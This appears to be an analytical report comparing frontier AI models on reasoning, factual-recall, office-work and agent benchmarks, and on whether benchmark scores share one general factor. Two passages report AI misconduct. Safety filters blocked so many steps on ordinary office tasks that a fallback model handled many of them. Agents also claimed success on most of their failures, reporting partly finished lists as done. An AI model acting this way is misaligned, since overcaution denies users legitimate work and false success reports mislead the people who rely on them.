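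Safety filters complicate Anthropic's scores. When Artificial Analysis tested Fable 5 in June, the model fell back to Opus 4.8 on about 8% of the index's tasks, mostly science questions from tests such as Humanity's Last Exam. Fable's scores on expert questions therefore partly reflect an older model's answers, and are probably a little lower than Fable would get alone.

### Research workflows

Terminal-Bench-Science tests whether an agent can do the technical work of a research project. In one task, the agent classifies 40 lakes on the Greenland ice sheet by how they drained, using a season of satellite images and an expert's written instructions. In another, it proves an inequality in Lean, a language for computer-checked proofs. An attempt succeeds only if it passes all of the task's tests.

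Researchers led by a team at Stanford University chose 70 tasks from 920 proposals, rejecting those that frontier models already solved easily. At the launch in August, Opus 5 scored highest, with 30.0%, according to Terminal-Bench. By October, Snorkel AI's leaderboard listed GPT-6 Astra at 68.1% and Opus 5.5 at 63.3%. Some of this jump may come from the selection, because the reviewers set the difficulty using Opus 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol. The tasks were therefore certain to be hard for those two models, but not necessarily for later ones.

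Snorkel AI reports a margin of ±3.2 points for Astra's score. That matches the standard error for 210 independent attempts, but the test made three attempts at each of only 70 tasks, and attempts at the same task may not be independent. The true standard error is between 3.2 and 5.6 points, so Astra's 4.8-point lead may be due to chance. Artificial Analysis found a similar gap of four points, which makes the order more believable, but it used the same tasks.

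Scores for a single model can differ by more than that. Fable 5.1 scores 40% on Snorkel AI's leaderboard and 52.6% in OpenAI's table. Astra's advantage in token efficiency is clearer. It used 2.3 billion tokens in Snorkel AI's run, while Opus 5.5 used 8.7 billion, though the total cost was about the same.

### Knowing facts and declining to guess

A model that doesn't know an answer can admit it or make something up. Jackson, Keating and colleagues (2025), in *AA-Omniscience*, introduced a test that measures this separately from factual knowledge. The original had 6,000 questions on 42 topics in fields such as law, health and software engineering. Models answer from memory, and Artificial Analysis' *AA-Omniscience v1.1* defines three measures for the current version:

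- Accuracy = correct answers / all questions
- Hallucination rate = incorrect answers / (incorrect + partial + not attempted)
- Net score = the percentage of correct answers minus the percentage of incorrect ones

On 17 November, Artificial Analysis ranked GPT-6.2 Astra second on accuracy, behind Fable 5.2, and measured Astra's hallucination rate at 59%. This rate covers only the questions that Astra failed to answer correctly. It gave wrong answers to 59% of them and declined or partly answered the rest. If a model with this rate got 75 of 100 questions right, it would get about 15 wrong and leave about 10 unanswered or partly answered.

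Fable 5.2 answers 79% of the questions correctly and has a net score of 67, so it gets about 12% wrong. Its hallucination rate must therefore be roughly 57%, almost the same as Astra's. Fable 5.2 leads because it answers more questions correctly, and it seems hardly more likely than Astra to abstain when it lacks the correct answer.

Google's models behave very differently. Carbon's net score of 54 and hallucination rate of 11% in late October imply that it answered about 59 of every 100 questions correctly and fewer than 5 incorrectly. At medium effort, its hallucination rate is only 4%. Carbon might be safer for people who can't check the answers, though those who can would get more from Fable 5.2.

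A low hallucination rate is not impressive by itself. LFM3-1.7B, a very small model, has one of the lowest at 8%, and a model that declined every question would have a rate of zero. Accuracy has the opposite flaw because it does not penalize wrong guesses. Guessing raises a model's expected net score only when the model is more likely to be right than wrong.

Opus 5 was 7 points more accurate than Opus 4.8, but its hallucination rate was 14 points higher, at 50%.

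### Solved open problems

Open problems test whether a model can find something that nobody knew, which a benchmark with an answer key can't do. The model also can't have memorised their solutions.

OpenAI announced two results on prime numbers obtained with GPT-6 Astra. The first relates to the twin prime conjecture, which states that infinitely many pairs of primes are only 2 apart. Mathematicians have approached it by proving that infinitely many pairs are at most some larger distance apart. For more than a decade, the smallest proven distance was 246. Julia Stadlmann recently reduced it to 240, and Astra then helped reduce it to 186. The second result improved a term in a bound on unusually large gaps between primes that had stood for more than 80 years.

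Mowshowitz (2026) says in *Fable 5.2 is the New Bazooka* that Anthropic's Fable 5.2 solved two open problems in theoretical physics. One is about the Hawking–Page transition, the point at which a black hole in a certain kind of curved space becomes more stable than hot radiation at the same temperature. Fable 5.2's solution covers weak coupling, where interactions are weak enough that physicists can calculate their effects step by step.

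These results show that both companies' models can do original research, but not which model is better. Each company chooses its own problems and has little reason to announce the ones its model couldn't solve. There is also no common scale for comparing a smaller gap between primes with a result about black holes.

The conditions also differ. Companies can use far more computation on a famous problem than a customer would, and human experts may choose the approach or repair the argument. Some results come from unreleased models, so they are weak evidence about the products on sale. Once a proof is public, a rival can't repeat the test fairly because its model could look up the answer.

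A fair contest would give every model the same unsolved problems and the same budget, and would report the failures. Epoch AI's FrontierMath: Open Problems comes closest. It has a shared list of unsolved problems, and specialists and custom programs check the solutions. But a solved problem is of little use for comparing later models, so the list is better for recording who solved each problem first than for ranking models.

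### One contest or several

The strongest models from Anthropic and OpenAI show little sign of differing in reasoning ability. Opus 5.5 and GPT-6 Astra tied on the reasoning half of HLE-Diamond, and chance could explain the gaps between them on CritPt and Terminal-Bench-Science. In Snorkel AI's results by field, Astra was ahead in four of the five sciences and behind in the physical sciences by one attempt out of 51.

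Weaker models perform less evenly across fields. Gemini 3.8 Flash succeeded in 23.5% of its attempts in the physical sciences but in none of its 51 attempts in the mathematical sciences. DeepSeek V4.1 Flash tied with Opus 5 at 27.5% in the physical sciences but scored only 11.8% in the mathematical sciences, where Opus 5 scored 25.5%. A model can evidently be good at one kind of scientific reasoning and poor at another, even if the two leading companies have mostly closed such gaps.

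No model leads in everything that "reasoning" tests measure. The bigger differences are in the abilities tested alongside reasoning. Fable 5.2 is best at recalling facts, Google's models are best at declining to guess, and GPT-6.2 Astra is best at research in a terminal.

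## Tool-use and office-work tests

No company leads in tool use overall. Google's models score highest on business workflows and professional documents, Anthropic's on long office projects, and OpenAI's on operating a computer and searching the web. Claude Fable 5.2, which tops the Artificial Analysis Intelligence Index, does not come first on any of the six tests below.

| Test | What the model does | Leader | Date |
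|---|---|---|---|
| AutomationBench-AA | Runs workflows across business applications | Gemini 4 Neon (79.3%) | December |
| AA-Briefcase | Produces documents for long projects | Claude Sonnet 5.5 (1811 Elo) | December |
| GDP.pdf | Answers questions about professional documents | Gemini 4 Neon (33.4%) | December |
| GDP.xlsx | Carries out requests on large spreadsheets | Gemini 4 Argon (38.3%) | November |
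| OSWorld 2.0 | Operates a desktop computer | GPT-6 Astra (72.6%, with partial credit) | September |
| BrowseComp | Searches the web for obscure facts | GPT-6 Astra (91.5%) | September |

The last two results come from OpenAI and are older than Fable 5.2, GPT-6.2 Astra and the Gemini 4 series, so they don't show which model leads now.

### From single commands to whole jobs

In the simplest tests, a model gets a request and a list of functions, such as one that returns the weather for a given city and date. It has to pick the right function and fill in the details. The Berkeley Function Calling Leaderboard started with calls like these, but most of its score now comes from other tasks. *Occamy-1.0* (2026), a report on an open model for office work, lists the weights for version 4: 20% for single calls, 10% for recognising that no function fits, 30% for conversations with several turns, and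 40% for agent tasks.

Customer service tests are somewhat harder. In τ²-Bench Telecom, an agent solves a problem for a phone company's customer, and only the customer can take some of the steps. Artificial Analysis' *AI Model Evaluations* now classes both this test and a later one set in a bank as legacy tests.

Models have largely mastered simple tool use. In *AutomationBench*, Shepard and Salimans (2026) report that Anthropic's small Haiku model scored 97% on workflows with explicit instructions and no distractions. Current tests are hard because the agent has to find the relevant information, notice which rules apply and finish every part of the job.

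### One workflow in AutomationBench

AutomationBench comes from Zapier, whose software connects business applications. The benchmark simulates 47 such applications, including email, calendars, spreadsheets and customer databases. The agent has two tools. One searches the descriptions of about 500 operations by keyword and returns the five best matches. The other carries out an operation, such as reading a spreadsheet or sending an email.

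Zapier's *AutomationBench AI benchmark leaderboard* shows one task from start to finish. A user announces that the company has closed the Meridian Corp Platform Deal, and wants the agent to mark it as won and notify the right team. The agent has to:

1. Find the deal in the customer database, where three customers have almost the same name. The right one is worth €120,000.
2. Convert the amount to dollars. A spreadsheet has an old exchange rate and a newer one of 1.30, which gives $156,000.
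3. Look up the customer's tier. An outdated row has it as mid-market, but the latest row has it as enterprise.
4. Find an email with the company's routing policy. Enterprise deals go to the executive team, and the support team also gets a notice if the customer has an urgent open case.
5. Check for such a case. There is one, but only on the record of the customer's parent company.

The grader makes six checks on the final state of the applications and does not use the agent's own report. Three are objectives, which require that the right deal has the status "won" and that the executive and support teams each have an email with the correct details. The other three are guardrails, each of which fails if a particular wrong team got a notice.

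Zapier counts a task only if every check passes. For AutomationBench-AA, Artificial Analysis runs 657 private tasks of this kind and gives partial credit, under a rule set out in Artificial Analysis' *Intelligence Benchmarking*:

score = 0 if the agent violates any guardrail; otherwise, objectives completed / all objectives

An agent that did not notify the support team would score 67% under this rule and zero under Zapier's. If it also notified the general sales team unnecessarily, it would score zero under both.

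The zero rule substantially lowers even the best models' scores. Gemini 4 Neon completes 94% of the objectives but scores 79.3%, according to Artificial Analysis' *AutomationBench-AA*, so it probably violates a guardrail in about one task in six. Artificial Analysis' *Announcing AutomationBench-AA* (2026) reported that the leader in July, Fable 5, completed 73% of the objectives and scored 48.6%, which implies violations in about one task in three.

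In September GPT-6 Astra took the lead with 68.5%, ahead of Grok 4.6 with 66.7%. This was not a clear lead, because each score has a standard error of up to 1.8 points on 657 tasks. Astra finished 41.6% of the workflows in full, while Artificial Analysis found that Fable 5.1 finished 32.1%, a gap too large for chance to explain. Partial credit can hide big differences. GPT-5.6 Sol was about nine points behind Astra with partial credit, but in OpenAI's results under the strict rule, Astra scored 41.4% and Sol 18.1%.

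Google took the lead in October, when Gemini 4 Argon scored 78%. Neon's 79.3% and Gemini 4 Carbon's 77.8% are too close to Argon's score to rank the three models, but all three clearly beat GPT-6 Astra's September result.

The newest models from the other two companies haven't closed the gap. Zapier also ranks models by business department under its strict rule, and Gemini 4 models lead in sales, marketing, operations, support and finance. GPT-6.2 Astra leads in human resources with 43.3% to Argon's 39.2%, a difference of about five tasks. Fable 5.2 isn't in the top two in any department.

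Safety filters may be limiting the performance of Anthropic's models. When Zapier tested Fable 5.1, the filter blocked steps so often that Opus 5 had to help with 260 of the 657 tasks, although these were ordinary office work.

Failures can also be hard for users to spot. In April, Shepard and Salimans found that Claude Opus 4.7 reported success in 72% of its failures, GPT-5.4 in 84% and Gemini 3.1 Pro in 91%. Often the agent had handled only some of the items on a list but reported the whole list as done.

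### AA-Briefcase and Elo ratings

AA-Briefcase has 91 tasks from four simulated projects, in data science, product management, banking operations and heavy-industry strategy. Each project lasts several weeks, with up to five tasks a week. The agent gets a folder of realistic material, such as chat logs, interview transcripts, board papers and spreadsheets, and has to produce finished files. It can run code but can't use the internet or ask questions.

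The tasks are set across several weeks, but a model does each one in a separate run and never sees its own earlier work. For later weeks, Artificial Analysis can give every model the same standard versions of the earlier documents. Unlike an employee, a model therefore doesn't have to deal in week four with a mistake it made in week one.

Language models grade the files in three ways. For the rubric, a judge checks the work against a list of pass-or-fail criteria, some of which depend on requirements buried in the source files. For analytical quality and for presentation, a judge compares two models' submissions for the same task and picks the better one or declares a tie. Each panel of judges has one model from Anthropic, one from OpenAI and one from Google. This limits any bias towards a judge's own model family, but may not help Meta or Moonshot, which have no model on the panels.

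The comparisons produce an Elo rating. If model A has rating R_A and model B has rating R_B, the expected share of pairings that A wins is

P(A wins) = 1 / (1 + 10^(−(R_A − R_B)/400))

In September, GPT-6 Astra's rating was about 90 points higher than GPT-5.6 Sol's. The exponent is −90/400 = −0.225, and 10^(−0.225) is about 0.60, so Astra should win 1/1.60, or about 63%, of their pairings. This percentage is only approximate for AA-Briefcase, because the combined rating also includes artificial matches made from rubric results.

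Artificial Analysis' *AA-Briefcase v1.1* gives these ratings for early December. The last column applies the formula to each model's gap to the leader.

| Model | Elo | Interval | Expected wins for Sonnet 5.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 5.5 | 1811 | 1802–1821 | |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 1796 | 1786–1807 | 52% |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | 1781 | 1770–1792 | 54% |
| Muse Wonder Full | 1729 | 1719–1739 | 62% |
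| Gemini 4 Neon | 1697 | 1686–1708 | 66% |
| Kimi K3.1 Pro | 1672 | 1662–1682 | 69% |

Sonnet 5.5's rating has hardly changed since October. Its lead over Opus 5.5 is unclear and depends on the effort setting. All three Claude models in the table ran at max effort. One setting lower, Opus 5.5 leads with 1758, followed by Fable 5.2 with 1737 and Sonnet 5.5 with 1736. Anthropic's lead over other companies is more convincing, though a different set of four projects might shrink it.

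No OpenAI model is among the top 15 entries, which suggests that GPT-6.2 Astra's rating is below 1653. That makes its first place on GDPx, Kan and colleagues' test of high-value professional work, even more surprising.

Anthropic's models have led AA-Briefcase since it launched in June. Fable 5 ranked first at launch (Artificial Analysis, 2026), and Fable 5.1 and Opus 5 were ahead in early September. Opus 5.5 also has the top rating, 1866, on GDPval-AA v2.1, Artificial Analysis's comparison of models' work on tasks from 44 occupations.

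### GDP.pdf and the all-pass rule

*GDP.pdf* (Garre, Ritchie and colleagues, 2026) tests how well models read long documents, a large part of office work, but involves no tools. It has 100 questions collected from professionals in ten fields, along with the original files. Experts wrote an average of about 13 yes-or-no criteria for each question, and an answer passes only if it meets all of them.

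This rule is one reason even the leader scores only about a third. A model with an independent 92% chance of meeting each of 13 criteria would pass 34% of the time (0.92^13). In an example from Artificial Analysis' *GDP.pdf Benchmark*, Gemini 3.5 Flash's answer about the genetics of Ehlers-Danlos syndrome, a connective tissue disorder, met 10 of 11 criteria but failed because it listed a related condition as a separate subtype.

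Another reason is that the test includes only questions on which at least two frontier models had made a serious mistake, such as a wrong final answer or an invented fact. Most of the mistakes came from reading a number from the neighbouring column, skipping a footnote or an exclusion, or quoting a section that a later amendment had replaced. When models erred on legal documents, they usually cited a clause that existed but did not settle the question. When a document did not contain the answer, models often made one up.

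The leading model has changed since September, but the top score has hardly moved. Artificial Analysis reported 33.2% for GPT-6 Astra on 4 September. Muse Wonder Full led in October with 33%, and Neon now leads with 33.4%, just ahead of Gemini 4 Hydrogen with 32.8%. None of these leads is clear, because a score from five attempts at each of 100 questions has a standard error of 2 to 5 points. Astra's score had changed to 31% five days after the September report.

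Surge AI, the company behind GDP.pdf, applied the same strict rule to spreadsheets in November. *GDP.xlsx* (Garre, Mehta and Chen, 2026) tested 20 model configurations on 70 workplace requests, with files containing 2.18 million filled cells in total. Agents could use spreadsheet tools, and any list they were asked for had to be complete, with nothing extra. Gemini 4 Argon passed 38.3% of its attempts, about twice the median of 19.3%.

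### Operating a computer and a browser

AutomationBench agents send requests directly to applications. Many older programs don't allow that, so an agent has to look at the screen and use the mouse and keyboard as a person would. *OSWorld 2.0* (XLANG Lab and collaborators, 2026) contains 108 such jobs, which take a person a median of 1.6 hours. In one, the agent files an expense claim through an outdated web portal. It has to collect receipts from an email account and charges from a bank's website, find the employee's details in an earlier report, and react to a new email that arrives while it works.

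A grader checks about 27 points per job. In June, Claude Opus 4.8 earned 54.8% of the possible credit but fully completed only 20.6% of the jobs. GPT-5.5 earned 49.5% of the credit and fully completed 13.0% of the jobs.

GPT-6 Astra's 72.6% is also a partial-credit score, so it doesn't mean that Astra finishes almost three quarters of the jobs. OpenAI used a newer version of the test and only the jobs that work offline. Claude Opus 5 scored 70.2% on the same jobs. The benchmark's creators reproduced Claude's score, while OpenAI ran the Astra test itself. With about a hundred jobs, the 2.4-point gap doesn't clearly show that Astra is better.

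The gap in web browsing is even smaller. BrowseComp has 1,266 questions whose answers are short but very hard to find online. The test is close to saturation, with Astra scoring 91.5%, Opus 5 90.8% and GPT-5.6 Sol 90.4%. Astra answered about nine more questions correctly than Opus 5.

### Why the lead is so scattered

Office work may combine several skills, such as planning, following rules and reading documents, with different models best at each. Companies may also differ in how much they have trained their models on tasks that resemble particular tests.

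Scores on similar office-work tests can move in opposite directions, which is some evidence that the tests measure separate skills. GPT-6 Astra scored 90 points higher than GPT-5.6 Sol on AA-Briefcase but about 45 points lower on an earlier version of GDPval-AA (Artificial Analysis, 2026). Within AA-Briefcase, Astra did better than Sol on analysis and the rubric but worse on presentation, where Sol still led every other model. Astra took 24 turns per task on GDPval-AA, compared with 45 for Sol, so it may have planned more efficiently but polished its work less.

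OSWorld 2.0 has a similar split. GPT-5.5 beat Claude Opus 4.7 by 51.2% to 43.9% on jobs that needed visual precision. Opus 4.7 led by 52.0% to 43.1% on jobs where the agent had to know when to ask the user a question, but there were only six of those. GPT-5.5 spent 78% of its effort on code and direct file operations, while Opus 4.7 divided its effort evenly between those and working through the screen.

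On AutomationBench in April, Opus 4.7 and Gemini 3.1 Pro had nearly equal scores, but Gemini failed 71% of the tasks that Opus solved. This suggests that the models have different skills, though part of the mismatch could be luck. Both models solved fewer than 10% of the tasks, and two runs of the same model might also have solved somewhat different ones. Shepard and Salimans don't compare repeated runs of the same model.

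There is also good reason to suspect that training on similar tasks raised Astra's score. OpenAI credits Astra's progress in office work partly to "targeted training for professional environments". Zapier has published 600 practice tasks for AutomationBench and suggests using partial credit as a reward for reinforcement learning, so any developer can train on tasks similar to the private ones. Astra's strict score is more than double Sol's, which is consistent with such training. But Astra's score on research work in a terminal nearly tripled at the same time, so it may simply have become a better agent.

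If practice material matters, the lead should change more often on tests that have a lot of it. Results so far fit this pattern. On AutomationBench-AA, which has hundreds of public practice tasks, the lead passed from Anthropic to OpenAI to Google between July and October. Anthropic has led throughout on AA-Briefcase, which has one public sample project. But two tests are weak evidence, and AA-Briefcase also rewards style, which may change more slowly from one model to the next.

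Google's results are harder to attribute to prior exposure to the test questions. It leads both GDP.pdf, which is entirely public, and GDP.xlsx, where 67 of the 70 tasks are private. Google had not yet taken the lead on AutomationBench-AA in July, when Gemini 3.5 Flash was third, but that model already had the fewest guardrail violations per task of the models in Artificial Analysis' launch results.

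The two explanations overlap, since a company can train a model both to follow rules in general and to do well on one benchmark. A developer could separate them by training a model on AutomationBench's public tasks and testing it on AA-Briefcase and OSWorld 2.0. If only the AutomationBench score rose, a lead on that benchmark would be weak evidence of skill at other office work.

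## Whether scores on different benchmarks rise together

A model that does well on one benchmark usually does well on others. In most studies since 2023, a single statistical component accounts for 50% to 90% of the variation in models' scores. But much of that variation is between weak and strong models. The best few models are so close in general ability that each can rank first on some benchmark because of its individual strengths or luck.

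### Correlation and principal components

Correlation measures how closely the scores on two benchmarks move together from model to model. To calculate it, subtract each benchmark's average score and divide by its standard deviation. If z_a and z_b are a model's rescaled scores on benchmarks a and b, the correlation is

r = average of z_a × z_b over all models

The Pearson correlation between two benchmarks is 1 if the models' scores lie on a rising straight line, −1 if they lie on a falling one, and 0 if there is no linear relationship.

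With these invented scores, every pair of benchmarks has a correlation of 0.80:

| | Coding | Reasoning | Tool use |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model W | 39 | 39 | 39 |
| Model X | 70 | 60 | 60 |
| Model Y | 60 | 70 | 60 |
| Model Z | 60 | 60 | 70 |

Principal component analysis (PCA) condenses a table like this into a few weighted sums:

1. Rescale each benchmark so that its variance is 1. Three benchmarks then have a total variance of 3.
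2. Find the weighted sum of the benchmarks that varies most between models, with the squares of the weights adding up to 1. This sum is the first component, and its variance is its eigenvalue.
3. Find the sum that varies most among those uncorrelated with the first component, and continue until no variance remains.

When all three correlations are 0.8, the best weights are equal, and the eigenvalue is the sum of any row of the correlation table:

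1 + 0.8 + 0.8 = 2.6

The first component has an eigenvalue of 2.6, so it explains 2.6 / 3, or 87%, of the variance. The other two have eigenvalues of 0.2 each. More generally, if every pair of n benchmarks has the same positive correlation r, the first component explains (1 + (n − 1)r) / n of the variance.

In this example, the first component mostly separates model W from the rest. X, Y and Z have the same total score, and each leads in a different domain. Removing W changes the correlations between domains from 0.80 to −0.5. The first component can therefore explain 87% of the variance even when a different model leads each domain.

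The percentage also depends on the number of benchmarks. Even if three benchmarks were unrelated, the first component would explain at least 33% of the variation. Researchers therefore often compare their components with those from randomly shuffled scores and keep only the ones that are clearly larger. Some use factor analysis, a method related to PCA that is designed to explain only the variation that benchmarks share.

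### The early studies

*AI Cartography* (2026) describes two extreme assumptions about benchmark scores: that every benchmark measures a separate, unrelated ability, or that one general factor accounts for everything benchmarks have in common. All the studies so far contradict the first assumption, but they disagree about how many factors there are.

Burnell, Hao and colleagues (2023), in *Revealing the structure of language model capabilities*, analysed the scores of GPT-3 and other models of its time on HELM, a public collection of language tasks. They found three factors, which they interpreted as comprehension, reasoning and core language modelling (predicting text). Models with instruction tuning, or training to follow requests, tended to reason better but predict text worse. They warned that their sample was small and that their statistical model fitted the data poorly.

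Their result is closer to a general factor than it looks. Their method spreads the shared variation over several correlated factors, so the largest explains only 33%. But the average correlation between their tasks was 0.56, so the first principal component of the same scores must explain at least about 58%.

Ilić and Gignac (2023), in *Evidence of interrelated cognitive-like capabilities in large language models*, used a much larger sample from the model-sharing site Hugging Face. The average correlation between their tests was 0.73, while people's scores on different mental tests typically correlate at 0.45 to 0.50. A general factor explained about two thirds of the variance in scores, and a second, weaker factor covered knowledge and reading.

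*Observational Scaling Laws and the Predictability of Language Model Performance* (Ruan, Maddison and Hashimoto, 2024) found that, among models that had only been pre-trained, one component explained nearly 80% of the variance in benchmark scores and three together explained about 97%. The two smaller components emphasised reasoning and programming. The paper also used simple benchmarks to predict how well models would work as agents. A formula fitted only to models weaker than GPT-3.5 accurately predicted GPT-4's results, which suggests that agent skills were already rising alongside other skills. *PACE* (2026) builds on this idea by proposing cheap tests without tools as a substitute for expensive agent tests.

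### "Claudiness"

In *Benchmark Scores = General Capability + Claudiness* (2025), Epoch AI applied principal component analysis to the scores behind its Capabilities Index. The analysis covers benchmarks created since 2023 and models with at least eight scores. Epoch AI filled in missing scores from the most similar cases, which may have made the benchmarks appear to agree more than they do.

The first component explained about half the variance. The most heavily weighted benchmarks all had positive weights, between 0.19 and 0.30, so it was close to a plain average.

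The second component was only borderline larger than random data would produce. It gave positive weights to agent tasks such as office work, operating a computer and playing the factory-building game Factorio, and negative weights to video questions, visual puzzles and the hardest tier of FrontierMath. The five models that scored highest on this component were all versions of Claude, and the five lowest were all from OpenAI, so Epoch AI nicknamed it "Claudiness".

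Zeng and Papailiopoulos (2026), in *You Don't Need to Run Every Eval*, also found a second component with older Claude models in four of the top five places, using data from May 2026. But their component had coding and long documents at one end, and competition mathematics and web-searching agents at the other. The two analyses agree more on which company's models stand out than on what those models are good at.

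Recent results only partly fit the "Claudiness" pattern. In September, Anthropic's Fable 5.1 led in software engineering on Epoch's index and GPT-6 Astra in mathematics, as the pattern predicts. But Astra also had the top score for operating a computer, a skill previously associated with Claude.

### Studies that include agents

*Harbor Adapters and Harbor-Index* (Shi, Lin and colleagues, 2026) is the most controlled study of agents. The researchers ran eight models from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google on 54 benchmarks, with three attempts at each of 6,627 tasks. The benchmarks included software repair, financial analysis, biology and cybersecurity, and even the question-and-answer tests let the models use tools and write files. When every model used the same harness, the first component explained 73.7% of the variance in scores. That share fell to 67.1% when the researchers added results from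 each company's own harness, because the harness also affected scores.

To find out how many of the 54 benchmarks were redundant, they selected them one at a time, always taking the one least correlated with those they already had. After 12, every remaining benchmark had a rank correlation of at least 0.7 with one of the 12. (A rank correlation compares the order of the models instead of their scores.)

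Scores on a few benchmarks were hard to predict from scores on the others. Predictions were typically off by about 6 percentage points, but by 17 for a test on biology figures and 20 for one on financial analysis. Some of this apparent independence may be noise. CodePDE, the first benchmark selected, has only five tasks, so luck could have affected its ranking.

Zeng and Papailiopoulos used published scores, most of them from AI companies' own publications. Their table covers 84 models and 133 benchmarks, including many agent tests, but has only 23% of the possible scores. They hid some of the known scores and tried to predict them from the rest. Describing each model with two numbers worked better than using more, and the median error was 4.6 points. This is accurate enough to tell a strong model from a weak one, but many of the gaps between the leading models are smaller than that. The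 predictions put 92% of the pairs of models they checked in the right order, allowing a margin of five points.

Two other analyses used fewer benchmarks. *A Neuropsychologically Grounded Evaluation of LLM Cognitive Abilities* (2026) found a single factor in scores from Artificial Analysis. *The Rise and Fall of G in AGI* (Krakauer, 2026) analysed five older tests of knowledge, science, mathematics and short programs, none of which involve agents.

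| Study | Method | Models | Benchmarks | Variance explained by the largest component or factor |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Burnell and colleagues | Factor analysis | 29 | 27 | 33% (82% for all three) |
| Ilić and Gignac | Factor analysis | 591 | 12 | 66% |
| Ruan and colleagues | PCA | 77 | 8 | Nearly 80% |
| Epoch AI | PCA | Those with at least 8 scores | Up to 39 | About 50% |
| Krakauer | PCA | 19 | 5 | 90% |
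| *A Neuropsychologically Grounded Evaluation of LLM Cognitive Abilities* | Factor analysis | 156 | 10 | 75% |
| Zeng and Papailiopoulos | PCA on complete parts of the table | 6 to 42 | 4 to 13 | 78% to 90% |
| Shi and colleagues | PCA | 8 | 54 | 74% |

The highest percentages come from studies with few benchmarks or few models, which partly explains why they are so high. Zeng and Papailiopoulos, for example, got 90% from four benchmarks, and the same from 13 benchmarks with only six models. The scores of six models can vary in at most five independent ways, however many benchmarks are used.

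### Why the best model still loses some tests

A simple calculation shows how a strong general factor and a split lead can exist together. Suppose model m's score on benchmark b is

score = G_m + e_mb

where G_m is the model's general ability and e_mb is how much better or worse it does on that benchmark than its general ability would suggest. Model A's general ability is 2 points higher than model B's. The extra term e has a normal distribution with a standard deviation of 3 points, and is independent for every model and benchmark.

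The difference between the two scores then averages 2 points, with a standard deviation of √(3² + 3²), or about 4.24. A wins a given benchmark if the difference is above zero. If Φ is the cumulative normal distribution, the probability of this is

Φ(2 / 4.24) = Φ(0.47) ≈ 0.68

A therefore wins any one benchmark about 68% of the time, three out of three about 32% (0.68³), and nine out of nine about 3% (0.68⁹).

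Suppose a researcher studies many models whose general ability has a standard deviation of 10 points. Any two benchmarks would have a correlation of 100 / (100 + 9), or 0.92. The first component of nine benchmarks would explain 93% of the variance, so the general factor would look very strong, but A would still almost never beat B on all nine tests. To have a 95% chance of doing so, A would need a lead of about 11 points, more than the standard deviation of the whole group.

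The numbers are invented, and the result depends on the assumptions. The 3-point variation covers both real strengths and luck, and it could differ from test to test. Independence is the most doubtful assumption, since a model that is unusually good at one coding test is likely to be good at others. If A's and B's particular strengths were the same on all nine benchmarks, A would win all of them 68% of the time instead of 3%. But A has only one rival here, and more rivals of similar ability would make a clean sweep less likely. In October, Claude Opus 5.5 led the Artificial Analysis index with the best result on only three of its nine tests, which is consistent with this example.

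Specialised models are an extreme case. Epoch AI says they may score low on its index even if they are very capable in their own field.

### Weak and strong models in one sample

The general factor could be strong simply because researchers pool models of very different ability. Among the leading models, the standard deviation of general ability might be 2 points instead of 10, which would lower the correlation between benchmarks in the calculation above from 0.92 to 0.31.

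Epoch AI found a median rank correlation of 0.73 between benchmarks, but some of them cover models from many years, which can raise the correlation. METR's time horizons, for instance, go from GPT-2 XL in 2019 to Claude Opus 4.5 in 2025, and almost any test would put those two in the same order. Epoch AI's *Benchmark scores are well correlated* says this helps explain why some benchmarks, such as METR's time horizons and FrontierMath, correlate highly even though current models differ on them.

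Krakauer tried to remove the effect of time by fitting a straight line to each benchmark's scores by release date, then analysing how far each model scored above or below it. The first component's share of the variance fell from 90% to 77%, still far more than chance would produce. General progress over time is therefore only part of the explanation. But the adjustment doesn't remove the effect of model size, since companies often release large and small models together. Shi and colleagues' study has the same limitation. Its eight models came out within about a year of each other, but range in size from the tiny GPT-5 nano to GPT-5.4.

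Krakauer also argues that the general factor is getting weaker. On the same five tests, it explained 92% of the variance among models from March 2023 to March 2024, and 77% among those from the following six months. Krakauer attributes the drop to companies specialising. However, each period had only seven models with complete scores. Scores on some of the tests were also starting to bunch together near the maximum, which lowers correlations.

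After removing the general component, Krakauer found mostly negative correlations between the benchmarks, and took them as evidence that models gain one ability at the expense of another. Arithmetic explains most of this pattern. The general component gives the five benchmarks nearly equal weights, so without it, each model's five remaining scores must add up to almost zero, and a high score on one benchmark must be offset by low scores on others. This alone would produce an average correlation of about −1/4, and Krakauer's average was −0.24. The correlations that stayed positive, between competition mathematics and hard science questions and between school arithmetic and programming, are more informative.

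### Related models, similar tests and scale

Statistical tests normally assume that each model is an independent case, but many models are versions of each other. In Burnell and colleagues' sample, 17 of the 29 models came from OpenAI or Cohere. Twenty versions of one model provide much less information than 20 unrelated models, so a result can look more certain than it is.

Ilić and Gignac removed near-duplicate models, which cut their sample from 3,862 to 2,415, and then to 1,599 or 591 under stricter rules. The results hardly changed. But for the smallest sample they judged similarity by the models' names and sizes, so two models with different names could still share an origin. Even unrelated companies train their models on much of the same internet text.

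Benchmarks can also correlate because they test similar things. Nine of Ilić and Gignac's twelve tests came from MMLU, a multiple-choice exam, and three of those nine correlated with each other at 0.98 or higher. Ilić and Gignac acknowledge that this may have inflated their general factor. In *Benchmark Scores Are Pipeline-Dependent* (2026), one component explains 95% of the variation in ten models' scores on a set of cybersecurity tasks.

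Similarity between benchmarks doesn't seem to be the main reason their scores rise together. Epoch AI sorted its benchmarks into mathematics, coding, reasoning and other subjects. The median correlation was 0.79 within a category and 0.68 between categories, so most of the correlation remains across subjects. The 54 agent benchmarks also had a strong general component despite their variety. All these tests may still miss the same abilities, because researchers prefer tasks that are easy to score.

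The last objection is that the general factor measures scale, meaning a model's size and the amount of computation used to train it, rather than ability. Ruan and colleagues' results partly support this. Within a family of models trained in the same way, the first component rose almost linearly with the logarithm of training computation. Kearns (2026), in *Quantifying construct validity in large language model evaluations*, argues that ordinary factor analysis confuses scale with ability. Kearns proposes a statistical model in which scale affects several abilities, which in turn affect scores, with some measurement error. The statistical model fitted a large set of public results better than ordinary factor analysis did, without needing a dominant factor.

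Ilić and Gignac found a correlation of 0.54 between a model's number of parameters and its general ability, which means that parameter count accounts for about 29% of the variance in ability. This suggests that scale doesn't explain everything, though parameter count is a crude measure of scale because it leaves out how much data a model learned from. Even if scale were the whole cause, scores would still rise together. The objection matters more for comparing leading companies, because if they train at a similar scale, their models could still differ in the abilities that Kearns separates from scale.

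### A common factor without a common mechanism

A general factor is a pattern in a table of scores, and it doesn't show that a single faculty produces all of a model's abilities. Krakauer points out that psychologists have argued over the same distinction in people for more than a century. In 1916 the psychologist Godfrey Thomson showed that a general factor could arise without any general ability if each test drew on many small abilities and shared some of them with other tests.

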